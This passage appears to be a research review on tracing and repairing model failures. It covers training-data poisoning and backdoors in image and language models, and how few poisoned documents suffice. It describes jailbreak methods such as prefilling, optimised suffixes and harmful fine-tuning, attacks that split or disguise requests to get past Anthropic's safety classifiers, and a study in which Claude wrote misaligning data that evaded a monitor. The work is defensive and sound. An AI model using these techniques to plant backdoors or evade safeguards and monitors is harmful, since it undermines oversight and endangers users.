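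This kind of tracing works only if the developer has kept the whole training set and someone has noticed the failure. If there are also good records of where each example came from, the trace can lead to a supplier or a breached server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on data they keep to themselves.

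### Why a backdoor can look like an ordinary feature

Most detectors look for something unusual about the poisoned data, which Khaddaj and colleagues argue may not exist. Pasting a small tennis ball onto a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", and antlers make a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to predict "deer". Both features work just as a planted trigger would, although nobody tampered with either dataset.

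Suppose two sets of cat photographs are identical, and some of the cats wear hats. An attacker added the hats in one set, and the cats' owners added them in the other. A detector whose only input is the photographs has to classify both sets the same way, so it must be wrong about one of them. Every detector therefore has to rely on an assumption about the attack or about normal data.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, and activation clustering assumes that poisoned examples separate from clean ones in the model's activations. Other methods assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, which can be false when the poisoned examples are correctly labeled. Another approach trains many models on separate parts of the data and chooses the answer with the most votes. If an attacker changes ten examples, at most ten models are affected, so an answer that leads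 by more than 20 votes can't change. But each model is trained on little data, which lowers accuracy, and the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned examples.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let *g*(*k*) be how strongly a model favours the given label on examples with some feature, when *k* training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

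*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*),

the effect of one more such example. Another photograph with grass in it changes a model very little, but another red square can change it a lot. If some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, an attacker could simply use that feature, and the defender would have no reason to worry more about the trigger.

To measure a feature's strength without knowing what the feature was, the researchers trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how each training example affected the models' output on every other example. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another, removed the most suspicious 10% of the data and retrained. The table shows accuracy on photographs that contain the trigger, so a low figure means the backdoor still works.

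| Poisoned data | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Poison doesn't help clean accuracy | Trigger is strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| 5%, correct labels, images altered to obscure the object | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 10%, correct labels, images otherwise unaltered | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

The strongest-feature method was the only one of these that worked in all eight of their settings, with accuracy between 83% and 85%. It lowered accuracy on clean photographs by about two to three points. Spectral signatures did badly in the first row, although Shan and colleagues had found it fairly accurate against a similar attack, possibly because finding most of the poison isn't enough. At 92.4% recall, the method would have left 380 of Shan's 5,000 poisoned images in place, and the backdoor in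 the first row needed only 750 in total.

The assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data failed at first in one setting, where 5% of the images were poisoned and mislabeled. A random half of the training set contained so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training on random samples of 30% instead solved the problem. A developer who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned would have to try several sample sizes, and training 100,000 models is already impractical for anything much larger than a small image classifier.

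An observed failure gives the tester information that the dataset alone does not. Shan's method only has to find the examples this failure depended on, without determining whether an attacker planted them. It would presumably identify the photographs of cats with hats in both sets. The developer may want to remove the link between hats and cats in either case, but would need records of where the photographs came from to accuse anyone.

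Tracing a failure is harder for someone who buys a finished model from a dishonest trainer. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such a trainer can make a backdoored model look exactly like an honestly trained one to anyone who lacks a secret key, so searching the model for a trigger would be useless.

### How much poison a language model needs

The image datasets in Shan's standard tests were 10% poisoned. Language models learn from text that anyone can publish on the web, and a successful attack needs to poison a far smaller share of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The models learned from the poisoned documents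 to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-weight model. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

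Larger models may be more vulnerable to poisoned training data. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones more readily learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data.

However, gibberish is easy to teach and measure, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that a commercial model goes through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch to German. The number of poisoned examples needed may not be constant for every attack either. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack where 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, and concludes that success depends on the share of poisoned examples. The result could also mean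 that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

### Tracing behaviour by gradients

A developer can't read billions of documents to find 250 manipulated ones, and automated screening can miss them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model while passing a monitor similar to one Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role play.

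Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, judge each training example by its effect on the model instead of its text. They calculate the gradients of the training examples and of some harmful responses, then rank the examples by how closely their gradients match those of the responses. This is a simplified influence function that leaves out the inverse Hessian, *H*⁻¹, because they need only a ranking, not an estimate of how much the loss would change.

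Storing full gradients would take far too much space. They compress each layer's gradient to a table of 32 by 32 numbers, and approximate that by two lists of 32 numbers, *u* and *v*. The match between a training example and a harmful response *r* is then

sum over layers of [*u* · *u*(*r*)] × [*v* · *v*(*r*)].

They also calculated gradients for only the last four blocks of the network. This let them process 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, whereas Shan's influence calculation had not finished after 15 days on a dataset of about the same size.

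The researchers tested the method on models that had been fine-tuned on insecure code and then became harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 similar examples of secure code. If the method works, the insecure code should match the models' harmful responses more closely than the secure code does. The AUC was 0.865 on a Mistral model but only 0.604 on a Qwen model, which is not much better than guessing.

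Even 0.865 is too low to find rare poison. If the scores of poisoned and harmless examples follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half the poison would also flag about 6% of the harmless data. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, the developer would have to search about 60,000 flagged examples to find 125 poisoned ones.

The scores are more useful for reducing a risk spread over many examples. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of a training set, about 188,000 examples, that best matched unsafe responses. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to one automated jailbreak, a larger reduction than when a language model chose what to remove. The removed group therefore contributed to the weakness, but most of the examples in it may have been harmless.

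### When clean data strengthens the poison

Even a perfect measure of what an example does on its own could miss a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. (Training on a model's output can pass on its habits even when the text seems unrelated to them, if both models started out the same.)

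Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users. The newly trained copy answered in German for 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Longer training didn't explain the result, because without the clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned ones produced at most 4% German answers.

The effect also occurred without this hidden transfer. An image classifier was trained on handwritten digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch and the wrong label "7". It then classified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 raised that to 60.5%. Adding the same number of other correctly labelled digits lowered it to 6.2%, so the clean data had to resemble the poisoned data to raise the rate. In a test with examples of a model cheating on tasks, the share of misaligned answers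 rose from 6.7% to 15.7% under the prompt used with those examples.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned data alone, the name Michael and the task of listing numbers always occur together, so the model could link German to either. It links German mainly to the task, because the task is a much larger part of the input and linking German to it takes a smaller change to the weights. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so no German appears. In the clean lists, the task appears without German, which leaves the name as the trigger.

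In a simple regression model of this process, the share of the trait that appears when someone mentions the trigger is

*L* = 1 ÷ [1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*_c)],

where *n*ₚ and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With *a* = 50, *c* = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the resemblance to the measured 72% isn't independent evidence. The formula also fails to explain why one model did learn German from 50,000 poisoned lists alone.

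This seems to contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters. But their fine-tuning experiments used equal numbers of poisoned requests and harmful requests that lacked the trigger and received a refusal. The refused requests already supplied the contrast, which may be why more clean data added little.

Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, on poison they had made themselves. If the effect is common, though, a developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone may wrongly clear it. Shan's method could wrongly flag the clean lists as poison, because it clears a cluster only if the attack still works without it, and here the attack would fail without those lists. To tell the poison from the clean data, a tester could keep all the examples and remove the suspected trigger. When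 Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

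## How do the findings change the training data and training method?

When testers trace a failure to poisoned examples, the developer can delete those examples and retrain. Cues the model learned from legitimate data, such as grassy backgrounds, faint textures and stock refusal phrases, are harder to remove because they appear in thousands of examples. The developer has to change what training rewards, either by adding or reweighting examples or by altering the training objective.

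### Attacking the images during training

The standard repair for fragile features is adversarial training. The developer attacks every training image before the model learns from it, then teaches the model the correct label for the attacked version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

min over *θ* of E[max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*)].

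Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *L* for its loss and *S* for the changes the attacker may make, such as altering each colour value by at most 8. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer then solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

One training step starts with a small batch of images. The developer runs PGD against the model as it currently stands, repeating

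new *x* = *x* + *α* × sign(slope of *L* at *x*)

and trimming any colour value that strays beyond the limit. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the weights have changed.

Suppose a classifier detects cats by adding an ear-shape score and a texture score, each with a weight of 1, and one cat photograph scores 0.9 on ear shape and 0.6 on texture. An ordinary training step (with the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1) raises the weights to 1.16 and 1.11. If an attacker can lower the ear score by 0.1 and the texture score by 1, the attacked photograph scores 0.8 and −0.4. Training on that photograph instead, from the same starting weights, raises the ear weight to 1.32 and lowers the texture weight to 0.84. After enough of these steps, texture counts for so little that the attacker gains almost nothing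 by changing it.

A model with a low worst-case loss would be safe from every permitted change, but PGD only estimates the worst case. To see how good the estimate is, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses were nearly the same every time, so an attacker who also uses gradients is unlikely to find a much higher loss.

When Crawford and colleagues repeated adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack at 8/255 rose from 0.7% to 61.6%. In 2017, Mądry's group had reached 46% on the same dataset. The price was a fall in ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%, which makes sense because fragile features do help to classify unattacked photographs. If all errors are equally bad, the trade pays off once more than about 9% of the images are under attack:

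6.3 × (1 − *q*) = 60.9 × *q*, so *q* = 0.094.

A developer who fears one disastrous error more than many trivial ones would accept it much more readily. The training also takes more computation, since ten attack steps per image mean roughly ten extra passes through the network, and Mądry and colleagues found that a robust model needs a considerably larger network.

The protection also fades outside the range of changes the developer planned for. The adversarially trained model was right on only 14.2% of images at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. About a quarter of the attacks that still succeeded at 8/255 exploited faults specific to that model, so sharpness-aware minimization could have prevented at most that quarter.

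### Rewriting examples so that a cue stops predicting

Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8/255 does little to reduce a model's reliance on backgrounds or telltale words, because changes that small can't replace one background with another, such as a lake with a lawn. Once testers have identified such a cue, the developer can add training examples in which the cue stays the same while the right answer changes.

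Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to reverse the verdicts of about 2,400 film reviews while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing unnecessary. One worker turned a "thoroughly captivating" thriller into a "thoroughly mind numbing" one and left the genre alone. If 100 of the original reviews mention horror and 80 of those are negative, the edited copies add 80 positive and 20 negative reviews that mention it. The combined data then has 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the verdict.

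A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3% of original test reviews but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both, it reached 81.7% and 92.0%, respectively. The researchers also edited sentence pairs for the task of judging whether one sentence implies the other. A classifier trained on only the second sentence of each original pair still got 69% right, which should be impossible without shortcuts. When trained on the combined data, it did barely better than guessing.

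The 92.0% probably overstates how well the method works a little, because the same pool of workers edited both the training and test reviews. A network trained only on edited reviews scored 89.1% on other edited reviews but 62.5% on originals, which suggests that it learned the workers' editing habits. Editing is also slow, at about five minutes per review, and the whole study cost $10,778.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) raises a more basic problem, which is that editors often change only some of the features that matter. Suppose a review calls a film gripping and adds that the audience applauded. If the editor replaces "gripping" with "dull" but leaves the applause, the applause now appears in both positive and negative reviews, just as the word "horror" does. The model then learns to ignore the applause, even though it is good evidence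 of a positive review. Having several editors work on the same review would reduce this risk, since Kaushik and colleagues found that two workers often edited different words, especially in long reviews.

### Giving rare examples more weight

Another method takes less work and uses the exceptions already in the data. Researchers often test it on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures that place land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. In the training set, the background matches the bird in two groups of 3,498 and 1,057 images. The exceptions are two groups of 184 and 56 images in which the background conflicts with the bird.

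A classifier that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%. If another uses only the bird and is right on 90% of each group, ordinary training favours the background classifier. Weighting the groups equally gives each image from the smallest group a weight of about 21 and each image from the largest about 0.34. The background classifier's weighted accuracy then drops to 50% while the bird classifier's stays at 90%, so training favours the bird classifier.

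Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the weights follow the model's mistakes. Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimization), looks for the weights *θ* that minimise

max over groups *g* of (average loss in *g*).

In effect, the group on which the model currently performs worst counts most in training. At first this failed in large networks because they can memorise 56 unusual pictures, which brings the training loss on those pictures so close to zero that multiplying it by 21 has little effect. The network then makes mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. Penalising large network parameters more heavily, or stopping training early, prevented much of the memorising and raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points in three tasks.

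### A model that knows the right feature but underuses it

A model that failed on ducks in fields could still recognise the birds, but it gave the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by replacing the Waterbirds backgrounds with plain grey. With the original backgrounds, a model with ordinary training was right on 73.8% of its worst group. On grey, it was right on 93.7%, almost as many as a model trained on balanced data (94.7%).

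A network's last layer turns its features into a score for each class, so retraining that layer can correct a wrong balance between good features. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced only the last layer of a trained network, fitting the new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

| Task and misleading cue | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
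|---|---|---|---|
| Birds: background | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Hair colour: gender | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs: negation | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments: mention of a social group | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

Retraining one layer takes minutes, and it did about as well as group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. Average accuracy fell, for example from 98.1% to 94.2% on the bird images, because the background was informative in the original mixture.

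Earlier training on ImageNet gave the bird model an advantage, but Kirichenko and colleagues found much the same in networks trained from scratch on pictures that joined an easy image to a harder one. When the easy half always matched the label in training, the network got every conflicting picture in its worst group wrong, yet a new last layer could often still classify pictures by the hard half. The exception was the pairing of digits with vehicles that Shah's team had used. If a cue always matches the label in training and is much simpler than the real signal, the network may hardly learn the signal, leaving little for a new last layer to use.

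Texture is also a harder case. Fitting a new last layer on the repainted photographs raised a ResNet-50's preference for shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023). They concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious cues.

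The groups still need labels, which Ravuru and Srivastava assigned automatically using the cues that had passed their counterfactual test. Each cue is a line of code that can sort examples. On the toxic comments, fitting a new last layer on these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that Kirichenko's team got from hand-labelled groups. On sentence pairs, the same repair was no better than ordinary training. The method that worked best there trains a small model on the cues alone and combines it with the main model during training, so that the main model gains little by learning what the cues already explain. This raised accuracy on HANS, a test in which shared words are misleading, by 12.6 points to 65.0%.

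Their results also show the value of testing whether a word pattern affects the verdict before repairing it. When they ran the repairs on film reviews for word patterns that predicted the verdict but had failed the counterfactual test, accuracy barely changed (92.1% before, 91.9% and 92.0% after). A repair can also reduce one kind of error while increasing another. Compared with a repair based on a simple list of insulting words, one version based on their cues wrongly flagged fewer harmless comments that mentioned a social group, such as a religion, but missed more toxic ones.

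### Refusals that last only a few words

Language models also have a shortcut, because safety training can look successful when it changes only the opening words of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its responses began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started its response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. The base model had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who begin like this don't go on to help.

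To see whether it had done so, they took harmful answers and compared the two models' predictions for each successive token. The predictions differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. The probability of a harmful answer is

*p*(first token) × *p*(the rest, given the first token),

and training can bring this close to zero through the first factor alone. With 0.001 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the product is 0.0009. If an attacker gets the model past the first token, the probability is 0.9.

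The usual training doesn't correct this. People who write example responses don't write ones that start helping with a burglary and then refuse. When training rewards the model for its own responses, a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer to lose reward.

This explains why several attacks work. In prefilling, the attacker writes the start of the model's response, which some services allow. Attackers usually optimise a suffix, a string added to the request, to make the model begin by agreeing. Varying the random settings produces many responses, any of which may open with something other than a refusal. Harmful fine-tuning also affects the first tokens most. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

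For the repair, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples that start badly and recover. Each has a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer and then, abruptly, a refusal. Half the time *k* is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model learns only the refusal, not the harmful start. To preserve its other abilities, they mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, and minimised

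0.2 × (loss on the refusals) + 0.8 × (loss on the harmless answers).

The table shows attack success rates before and after this training. The last four rows come from attacks that the examples did not imitate.

| Attack (test set) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
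| Varied random settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied random settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In a general helpfulness test, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. The two models' predictions now differed well into the harmful answers, as the researchers had intended. The researchers changed the suspected cause and the attacks weakened, which is better evidence of a root cause than the token-by-token comparison. But the suffixes still worked almost one time in five, so shallow refusals cannot be the only reason they work.

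The repaired model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning, so Qi and colleagues changed the fine-tuning formula to penalise large shifts in the first five tokens. The attack success rate after training on harmful examples was then 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned most harmless tasks about as well, but it scored 37.4% instead of 41.7% on a set of mathematics problems. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use this method. It doesn't help once the weights are public, because an attacker can then choose the formula.

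Later work suggests other ways to make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tests safety training in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe response, staged training suppressed the unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and the models resisted prefilling better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that if a developer interrupts a harmful answer with the tokens that normally open the model's turn, the model's internal state at those tokens clearly indicates the harm. This signal gets clearer as the answer gets longer, and it is much weaker at the tokens of the answer itself. As with the grey backgrounds, the model seems to have the information it needs but to make too little use of it.

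### Letting attributions choose what to suppress

All the repairs for spurious cues so far need someone, or a program, to name the cue and test it. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, try to skip this step by running LIME during training. They flag a feature if LIME gives it a high score that a reference model does not support, if a tiny change to it moves the output a lot, or if its LIME score varies widely between altered copies of an image. They blank out the flagged features, add attacked images and minimise

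ordinary loss + *α* × loss on attacked images + *λ* × average squared slope at the flagged features.

The last term makes the output less sensitive to those features. Then they run LIME again and repeat.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD at a strength of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) rose from 44.1% to 71.4%. But the 44.1% comes from an undefended model, and the method includes adversarial training, which could have produced the whole gain. Crawford's adversarially trained model kept 83.2% at 3/255 without using attributions, although it was a larger network and the attack settings differed. The refined model also averaged 84.8% under the same attack on images that the researchers had blurred or otherwise degraded, far more than on clean ones. This is puzzling because degraded images are normally harder, so the two tests probably used different training or settings. On foggy images at a strength of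 0.03, accuracy was only 2.0%.

The reference model is the weakest part of the design. Wang and colleagues assume that it uses the right features for each class, but it is an ordinary ResNet-50, and models of that type rely heavily on texture and small details. If the reference model shares a shortcut with the model under repair, LIME will find the shortcut in both and the method will not remove it. If the reference model has not learned a good feature, the method may suppress that feature. Agreement between two models trained on similar data mostly shows that both learned the same features. A safer design would use attributions to identify candidate features and a counterfactual test to decide which to suppress.

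### When one repair strengthens another shortcut

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad repair if the data contain a second cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) used pictures of city and country cars in which the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model loses when one or both cues are misleading.

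| Repair | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO with background labels reduced the model's reliance on backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. Balancing the backgrounds doesn't change the objects, which still match the car 95% of the time in every group, so they become the easiest cue left. An attacker who had been moving cars to unusual places could switch to placing a cow beside them. The repaired model did better than before when both cues misled it, but a retest with new backgrounds alone would have made the repair look far more successful than it was.

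The same thing happened with real photographs. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and adding a similar watermark to test images cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Repainting the training photographs, the remedy for reliance on texture, leaves the watermark visible and makes it stand out more. After the researchers fitted a new last layer on repainted pictures, the watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 before.

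One answer is to label both cues, which reduced the worst loss in the table to 16.4 points but also lowered accuracy on the usual mixture of pictures from 97.6% to 91.6%. The other is Li and colleagues' method, the Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, one for swapped backgrounds and another for swapped objects. A further layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the others accordingly. Accuracy on the usual mixture was 96.7%. The method doesn't need cue labels for each picture, but the developer must know every type of cue in advance. Nobody had suspected the watermark, so after each repair the developer has to search for new cues as well as retest the old one.

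### Did the model learn the lesson or the attack?

The quickest response to a successful attack is to add copies of it to the training data with the right answers. The model can then lower its loss either by no longer relying on the feature that the attack exploited or by learning to recognise the attack. If every example with a certain role-play opening ends in a refusal, the opening becomes a new spurious cue for refusing, as probably happened with Claude v1.3.

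Adversarial training on images partly avoids the problem because the developer computes new attacks at every step, so the model can't succeed by remembering old ones. The model can still specialise in the kind of change those attacks are allowed to make, as the fall to 14.2% at 16/255 suggests.

To find out which of the two a model has learned, testers can hold back a whole family of attacks from training. For example, five families of jailbreak might each succeed 40% of the time. The developer trains on four of them, and their success rate falls to 2%. If the fifth still succeeds 38% of the time, the model has learned to recognise only the four families it was trained on. A fall to 10% would mean that the training has probably reduced a weakness that all five exploited. Testers should repeat the test with a different family held back each time, in case the result depends on which one was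 chosen. They should also send harmless requests in the same format as the attacks, because a model that refuses everything unusual would pass the first test.

Qi's experiment fits this design, since the training examples imitated only prefilling. Success fell by more than 90% for prefilling, by 50% and 71% for the suffixes, and by 79% and 99% for varied random settings. The benefit clearly spread beyond the attack in the training data. But the suffixes and random settings also work by changing how the response opens, so these families are closer relatives than their names suggest, and harmful fine-tuning, which can retrain the refusals themselves, still got through. A held-out family is a demanding test only if it reaches the model by a different route, and developers rarely know every route in advance. (Go-playing programs trained against known attacks ran into this problem, as the next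 section describes.)

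## When do the findings call for a change of architecture, and does it hold?

New training data can change how much weight a model gives a feature, but only if the model receives that feature. A spam filter that reads only text can't learn to catch words inside an image, however many such messages the developer adds to the training set. To check for this problem, a tester can look for two cases that need different answers but give the model the same input. The model must get at least one wrong, so the developer has to change what it receives.

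### Two filters that each read half a conversation

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read the model's response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past both. One splits a harmful request into scattered, harmless-looking pieces for the model to put together. The other gets the model to answer in disguised language, which sometimes makes sense only alongside the prompt.

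The disguised answers are a clear case of missing information. The same paragraph about gardening might be real advice in one conversation and coded instructions in another. A filter that reads only responses can't tell the two apart, and training it on more responses won't fix this.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two filters with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the response alongside it, a few tokens at a time. They ran the existing type of prompt classifier on the whole exchange without training it specially for this, so better training data can't explain the improvement. But the exchange classifier is larger than the old response filter, so some of the improvement may come from its size. Using the larger model to read responses also increased computation by about 50%.

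Outside testers could earn up to $35,000 for a single strategy that got detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it got at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The table includes two later, cheaper designs.

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Relative cost | Share of real traffic refused |
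|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally vulnerable and every attempt were independent, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier about 25% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

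### Making the exchange classifier cheaper

In the third design, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. But much of the saving came from newer models and faster software.

The fourth design starts with a probe on the internal state of the guarded model itself, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed that state. By the researchers' estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion weights takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the final score is

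0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% and argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output. That may be true, but some jailbreaks make a request look less harmful inside the model, so the probe can still miss attacks.

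Training the probe posed a problem, because each label describes a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighted each position's loss in proportion to

exp(*z* ÷ *τ*),

where *z* is the averaged score and *τ* was 1. If *z* is −3 in the opening and 3 in the harmful part, a position in the harmful part counts about 400 times as much. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless at almost no cost.

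Together, the three designs that read whole exchanges had 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. On the same assumptions as before, chance alone would produce a difference this large between them and the separate filters only about 4% of the time. This is better evidence, but the testers of the last two designs faced four new questions and a different reward scheme. The bounty also understates what determined attackers can do. Outside the bounty, experts using automated tools and a lot of effort found jailbreaks that worked across the questions on the third design.

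### Editing the layer that carries a backdoor

Sometimes the right information reaches a network but one part of the network handles it badly. A developer may be able to repair only that part. This changes the network's weights rather than its design, but like a change of architecture, it starts with locating the fault.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, start with a picture that triggers the fault and a cleaned copy. They gradually change one into the other and use Integrated Gradients, the attribution method researchers had applied to MalConv, to estimate how much each layer contributes to the change in the model's answer. They then pick the layer where an edit should help most.

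The edit treats a layer as a table that turns an input *k*, the key, into an output *Wk*. The aim is for the bad picture's key, *k**, to produce the output that the clean picture produces. The new weights are

*W′* = *W* + *Λ*(*C*⁻¹*k**)ᵀ,

where *C* summarises the keys that the layer normally receives and *Λ* sets the size of the correction. Multiplying by *C*⁻¹ steers the change away from features that ordinary pictures use.

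Suppose a layer scores "dog" as 1 × fur + 5 × red square, so *W* is (1, 5). In a sample of 100 pictures, 99 show fur without a square and have the key (1, 0), and one shows both and has the key (1, 1). Then *C*⁻¹*k** is (0, 1), and adding −5 times this vector to *W* changes it to (1, 0). The square no longer affects the score, and fur counts as much as before.

Editing a backdoored CIFAR-10 model using only one cleaned picture cut the trigger's success rate from 99.94% to 1.34%. Overall accuracy went from 93.67% to 93.65%. Ordinary fine-tuning on one cleaned picture left the trigger working 73.07% of the time, and always editing the last layer left it working 2.57% of the time. The repair also worked against triggers in other positions, which succeeded 9% to 10% of the time after the edit.

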